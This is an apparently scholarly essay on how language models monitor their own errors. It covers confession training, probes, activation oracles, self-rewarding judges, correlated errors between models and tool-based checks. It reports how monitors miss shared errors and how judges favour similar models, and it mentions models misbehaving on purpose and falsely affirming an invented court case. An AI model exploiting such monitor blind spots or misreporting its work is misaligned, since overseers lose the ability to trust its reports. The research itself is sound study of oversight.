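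The word-count model's reasoning already contained evidence of its failure, a note that its counts might not be exact. Barak and colleagues report that models are less likely to confess when they failed through confusion than when they misbehaved on purpose. For example, a model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty can honestly report that its date is correct. Because the judge doesn't need known answers, OpenAI can use the method on almost any task, but the judge may also miss the error. Confession training therefore improves the reporting of errors that a model can recognise, but there is no evidence yet that it reduces shared errors.

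Barak and colleagues see an advantage in using the same weights for the answer and the report, because the model can draw on its earlier activations, including reasoning it never wrote down. They haven't yet tested whether models report more accurately on their own answers than on another model's.

### Training a model to notice its own states

In the injection experiments, models usually failed to notice a concept that a researcher had added to their activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect these injections using 500 concepts, then tested them on 121 others. The external signal was the researchers' knowledge of which trials contained an injection. Training raised the detection rate of the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, from 7.9% to 95.5%. The trained model also named the right concept in 71.2% of trials and gave no false alarms.

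Gemma 2 9B had learned to recognise one family of disturbances rather than unusual states in general. The researchers also tested it on injections computed by other methods and adjusted to the same size. It detected most of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as the ones in its training, but at most 9% of those that pointed in other directions.

Detecting injections did not help the models resist them either. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used injections that pushed models towards a particular wrong answer to a trivia question. Gemma gave that answer 14.1% of the time before training and 39.6% after it, partly because strong injections made the untrained models write gibberish, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also cut Gemma's score on school maths from 82.8% to 13.0%.

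Training a model to predict its own behaviour has had similarly limited success. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions with what they did in nine behavioural tests, such as whether they gave in to pushback. The correlation was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. But their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, and the gains didn't transfer broadly.

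A model trained to report on itself can still reveal something that isn't obvious from the training data. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), models that had picked up bad habits from narrow sets of examples sometimes described the general habit, such as a tendency to say untrue things. An auditor could use such a warning, although it doesn't show which answers are untrue.

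### When the model is its own judge

All these methods take some information from outside the model, but others rely on the model's own judgement. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its answers according to principles written by people. The model itself decides whether an answer satisfies them. Tayal and colleagues credit Constitutional AI with showing that models can evaluate text in this way, and later self-critique methods built on it.

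Weizhe Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding training in 2024. The model rates its own answers, and training makes it more likely to give answers like those it rated highly. As with sharpening, this can improve the model's answers or entrench its errors.

Suppose a model gives the wrong date for a treaty in 60% of its answers. When asked to judge between a wrong answer and a right one, it picks the wrong one 60% of the time. For simplicity, suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by the odds that the judge picks it. If the judge is a frozen copy of the original model, the share of wrong answers rises to 84% after three rounds.

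If the judge changes along with the model, its preference for the wrong date grows too, and the share of wrong answers reaches 96%. The judge would rate the model's answers higher in every round, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would think the model was steadily improving. Freezing the judge slows this process but doesn't correct the original error. A frozen judge that instead preferred the right date 60% of the time would cut the share of wrong answers to 31% over the same three rounds.

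In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) compared a fixed judge with a changing one. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on criticisms of what its answers lacked, written by either a frozen copy of the model or the current model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then compared 1,000 answers from each trained model with the original model's. It preferred the trained model's answers 52.0% of the time after training with the fixed judge, 51.3% with the changing one, and 49.9% with random ratings.

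None of these differences is statistically significant. Stranges and Yang hypothesize that a changing judge might make the feedback unstable. Their experiment measured which answers another model preferred, not which were correct, so it couldn't have shown whether the generator and judge had come to share more errors.

### What training stores in the weights

Training with an answer key can add information to a model's weights, which the model can then use on a second pass without outside help. After SCoRe training, for example, Gemini revises its answers alone, but it learned when to revise from an answer checker.

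But the same signal usually trains the generator as well. In one version of S²R, a single answer key scores both the model's solutions and its verdicts on them. If the key has the wrong date for a treaty, training teaches the model both to give that date and to approve it. Even with a perfect key, the model's remaining errors may be hard for it to catch, because the errors it learned to recognise may be largely the ones it also learned to avoid.

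The self-checking a model learns in training can also go out of date. The model that learned from a fixed set of old errors got worse at correcting its own errors as training changed the kinds it made. Practising on current errors solves this only while the practice continues. If a developer later trains the model for something else, it may make new kinds of mistakes that it hasn't learned to catch.

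SCoRe and S²R both helped models catch more of their own errors, but they may have improved the models' checking of others' errors just as much. Repeating Jin and colleagues' comparison before and after training would show whether errors became less shared, but none of these studies did this.

There is also little evidence that such training helps with tasks beyond the original ones. SCoRe improved performance on programming problems outside its training set, but both sets consisted of short programs. Ma and colleagues trained on maths and found higher scores in logic, code and general reasoning, but they measured whether the answers were right, not whether the model's checks were accurate. Their best model scored 61.6% in logic, the same as the ordinary instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

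A model rewarded for checking its algebra could plausibly transfer procedures to other tasks, such as substituting a solution back into an equation or leaving an answer alone unless it finds a definite fault. But those rewards don't teach it facts it never learned, such as when a treaty was signed.

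## Building a monitor that is partly separate

A model trained to check itself still uses the same weights for monitoring and generating. A developer can separate the monitor further from the generator by using a fresh conversation, a different model or a program that involves no language model. She can also have the monitor read the generator's activations with a probe or an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The table lists these designs roughly in order of how much they share with the generator.

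| Monitor | Conversation | Weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, later in the conversation | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Same model, fresh context | Separate | Shared | Shared |
| Activation oracle | Shared through the activations | Mostly shared | Shared, plus its own examples |
| Probe | Shared through the activations | Shared through the activations | Its own labelled examples |
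| Different model | Separate | Separate | Largely shared |
| Web search | Separate | Separate | Often the same pages |
| Program or proof checker | Separate | Separate | None |

### The same model in a fresh context

The easiest design is to copy the question and answer into a new conversation and ask the same model to review them. In tests by Khullar and colleagues, models rated their own code patches more accurately this way than in the conversation that had produced them. Changes to the wording of the request, such as telling the model to judge objectively or fairly, affected its ratings only slightly.

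A fresh context can remove errors that began in the conversation. Suppose a model misreads a request in its first reply and builds on the misreading for the next ten. A reviewer that receives only the request and the final answer may read the request correctly. But it will lack anything useful the user added later, so it may object to a right answer. The developer therefore has to decide which parts of the conversation to give the reviewer. If she has the model summarize the conversation instead, the summary will probably contain the misreading too.

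Errors that come from the weights remain, and Jin and colleagues' models mostly repeated their mistakes even in a fresh context.

Shared weights can also affect the decision whether to check. *Think²* (2026) describes a controller that sends simple questions to a fast process and difficult ones to a slower process that looks for errors. The controller uses the same base model that answers the questions. If that model is confident of a wrong date for a treaty, it may well classify the question as simple and skip the slower check.

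### Reading the activations

A probe is far simpler than a language model. The usual kind multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researcher chooses w and b to fit examples already labelled right or wrong.

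The probe's standard of truth comes entirely from those labels. If they come from an answer key, the probe estimates how closely an answer's activations resemble those of answers the key marked wrong. If they come from the model's own verdicts, the probe only predicts those verdicts. The probe that predicted Gemma's verdicts so well was trained this second way. Kumaran's probe for correctness, on a later Gemma model, did much worse.

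A probe can therefore share an error with the generator in two ways. If the answer key has the same wrong date as the generator's training text, the probe learns to accept that date. Even with a perfect key, the probe can't flag a wrong date if the generator's activations for it look like those for a right one.

An activation oracle replaces the single score with an answer in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one as follows:

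1. They record the model's activations, v, at one or more tokens while it processes a text.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle that contains a placeholder for each recorded token, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded list at its placeholder, scaled to the size of the activations already there, so that h becomes h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.
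4. The oracle continues from there and writes an answer.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model it reads, and training adds a relatively small set of adjustments. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model had received. In others, it predicted the words before or after a passage. A third group consisted of yes-or-no questions made from labelled datasets, including questions about whether a statement was true. The oracle therefore depends on labels to judge truth, much as a probe does. It may also have the model's wrong treaty date in its own weights.

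To test whether oracles could find facts that weren't in the text, the researchers trained models on biographies of 100 invented people. They recorded a model's activations on a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for a detail such as the person's favourite food. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for open-weight models and 35% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open-weight models answered over 80% of such questions correctly. The comparison is a little unfair to the oracle, because a model that has read only a name may not yet have retrieved the person's favourite food.

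Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty. An oracle could identify invented claims from a single token's activations, but in an informal comparison, simple prompts also did well at this.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training examples and gave the oracle activations from several layers. Its score on their new benchmark, where guessing scores 0, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They report that it still frequently makes things up.

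Some of the oracle's mistakes are random enough that repeated sampling can filter them out. In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that a model was hinting at in a game, and it was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then drew ten answers for each item and kept only the items where at least eight answers agreed. The agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of the items met this threshold.

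An oracle can also succeed using only information that a reader could get from the text. It may reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, a problem Bauer and colleagues call text inversion. It would then be much like a fresh-context reviewer with a poor copy of the conversation.

One of their results suggests that oracles could help diagnose how a model went wrong. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, an oracle that read the activations from the last 50 tokens scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than Qwen3-8B itself scored with the full text. For narrow questions, though, even oracles with extra training on the task did no better than simple probes.

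### A state vector for a group of models

Some designs use several models and a set of numbers that controls how they work together. Sethi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose a "metacognitive state vector" with five parts: emotional response, correctness, resemblance to past experience, conflicting information and the importance of the problem. Its values determine whether one model answers quickly or several deliberate in roles such as expert and critic.

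Several of these numbers could help decide how much effort a question deserves. A question about a drug dose is more important than one about a film, for example, but its importance isn't evidence that the answer is wrong. Correctness and conflict scores are more direct evidence of an error. However, comparing models can reveal an error only if they disagree, and a correctness score needs a source of facts. If the models themselves supply those facts, they can give a shared mistake a high score.

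Sethi and colleagues present a framework, but calling a number "correctness" doesn't show that it separates right answers from wrong ones. To test that, a researcher would calculate the vector for both right and wrong answers, report its AUROC, and compare the whole system with a simpler way of combining the same models.

The simplest way is a majority vote, which *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested with 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

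The paper attributes the poor result to these shared mistakes. They must be part of the explanation, but giving every model an equal vote also lets weaker models outvote the best one. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is weak evidence of knowledge.

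### Independent authors, common mistakes

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed. To make critical programs more reliable, some proposed having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote among their outputs. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without collaborating. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the cases, two or more versions failed together, about ten times as often as they would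 have if their failures had been independent.

The programmers had not copied each other, but some had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers. Others had made different mistakes that affected the same difficult cases. Programs written separately can therefore have correlated failures, because the same parts of the problem are hard for all the programmers.

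Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text, often with similar methods. A different model can still be a useful critic. Gemma accepted fewer of GPT-4o's wrong trivia answers than of its own. In tests by Tang and colleagues, o1-mini gained the most from criticising other models' solutions.

A critic can give the right verdict without finding the mistake. Tang and colleagues had people examine critiques from an earlier benchmark that scored only verdicts. The verdict was right in 81.3% of them, but about a third of those critiques were of low quality. A user who only wants a warning may not mind, but a generator that has to repair its answer needs a critique that identifies what is wrong.

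### Measuring how alike two models' errors are

Suppose a critic answers each question itself and approves the generator's answer only if the two match. The share of wrong answers that it approves is then

P(critic also wrong | generator wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong)

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the last factor for every pair of models on two leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. The chance figure is lower because most questions had ten options.

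If a critic is wrong on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong, and the two give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the critic approves 30% of the generator's errors. If their wrong answers matched only at the chance rate, it would approve 17%.

After accounting for the other factors in the analysis, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. Choosing a critic from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different errors.

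Some of this agreement may not come from shared training. The chance figures hold only if every wrong option is equally tempting, but test writers often include one that most people who make a mistake will pick. Some answer keys may also be wrong, so two good models could both give the right answer and be marked wrong. This could make the most accurate models look especially alike, because faulty keys would account for a larger share of their recorded errors.

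*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found cases where the answer key might be wrong. All 37 models tested were marked wrong on the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. They all chose the same option on one of these questions, and 36 of the 37 did on six others. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that also uses the probabilities models assign to each option. Two models that give an option 51% and 99% choose the same answer but are quite different. The measure, called CAPA, begins with how often the models would agree if each picked an option according to its probabilities:

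c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum covers all the options for a question. Goel and colleagues compare this with the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally good at the task:

c_exp = p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) · (1 − p̄₂) · average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

In this formula, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. The similarity of the two models is

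κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ is 0 for independent models, and positive if they agree more often than their accuracy explains. For example, suppose every question has four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 0.7. Independent models would agree 52% of the time, since 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 64%, κ is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because better models were more similar to the judges, but after allowing for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version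 of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

Kim and colleagues describe how such errors happen. When a judge mistakes a wrong answer for the right one, it gives a mark to every model that makes the same mistake and marks down models that answer correctly. An unreliable judge can therefore overrate weak models and underrate strong ones.

Both teams found that better models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of about the same accuracy from other developers, and similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, replacing an old critic with a newer one might improve the critic's knowledge but also make its mistakes more like the generator's.

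This evidence is limited because both teams relied mainly on multiple-choice questions and most of their models date from 2024 or earlier. Goel and colleagues also say they haven't shown that similarity causes the judges' favouritism. To do so, they would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody has a good method for that.

Differences between models can also help in training. In another of their experiments, a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more on tasks where the two were less alike at the start. A weak critic whose knowledge differs from the stronger model's may therefore be more useful than its accuracy suggests.

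### Checking with tools

A tool can check an answer without judging it the way a language model does. A computer can run a program and compare its output with the expected one. A proof checker can test each step of a formal proof. A search engine or database can retrieve a document the model has never processed. With that document in its context, the model has more information than the question alone, so Mason and Anand's first impossibility proof doesn't apply.

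Each tool checks something narrower than whether the answer is right. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. All 27 programs passed, but 21 of them failed at least once in the million cases that followed. The worst failed on nearly 1%, and a program with that failure rate has about a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests.

The generator's errors can also appear in the tests. Suppose a model treats every fourth year as a leap year. It writes a calendar program, along with a test that requires the program to accept 29 February 1900. The program passes, although 1900 was not a leap year. The computer ran the test correctly, but the test and the program contained the same error. A test written by someone else, or copied from an official calendar, would have exposed it.

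With proof checkers, too, the formal statement may not match the user's question. If a user asks about positive whole numbers and the model writes a statement that includes zero, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with what the user meant.

Web search is only partly separate from the model, because models learn from much of the same web that search engines index. If most pages give the wrong date for a treaty, the search may return the same error that the model learned. An archive with a copy of the treaty would be a better check, as the court's own records were for *Varghese*.

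### When the monitor is no longer the self

In these designs, a more separate monitor is less likely to share the model's errors, but it also seems less like self-monitoring. A model that reviews its own answer with its own weights is clearly monitoring itself, but it may approve its errors for the same reasons that it made them. A court clerk who checks the answer has none of those reasons, but nobody would describe the clerk's search as the model standing back from its own thinking.

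One reply is that designers choose where the "self" ends. Ji and colleagues count document retrieval, separate verifiers, memory and tools as possible parts of a self-governing system, provided that the system interprets their output and acts on it. By this standard, a model connected to a legal database can monitor its citations even if the model alone can't. Similarly, an accountant who compares her books with a bank statement is checking her own work, although the bank wrote the statement.

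The reply seems right about reliability. Epistemic distance depends on whether the monitor and the generator fail independently, and whether they are the same model is a poor guide to that. A reader can find a misprint in a multiplication table by checking it against the table's other entries. Two models from different companies, however, may give the same wrong answer nearly every time. A developer should prefer the monitor that catches more of the generator's actual errors at the same rate of false alarms, whether or not it is separate from the generator.

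When a model with a database catches cases it has invented, this shows what the combined system can do. A user who has only the model won't get the same protection. Anyone who reports that an AI system can check itself should therefore say which parts did the checking.

A more separate monitor can also lose information. A critic from another company normally has only the generator's text, whereas confession training relies on the model's access to reasoning that it never wrote down. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained small agents, which were not language models, to cooperate by exchanging symbols. The agents learned to detect when a message differed from the one they had meant to send, but only if the environment echoed their messages back. This check compares the external echo with a record that exists only inside the agent, so it can catch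 a garbled message but not a mistake in what the agent meant to send.

A language model with tools often still decides when to use them and what their output means. If it is confident of a wrong date, it may not look the date up, or it may dismiss a document that contradicts it. A developer can take these decisions away from the model by having the system look up every citation and show the user the record itself. Schwartz would then have seen an empty search result for *Varghese* instead of an assurance that the case was real.
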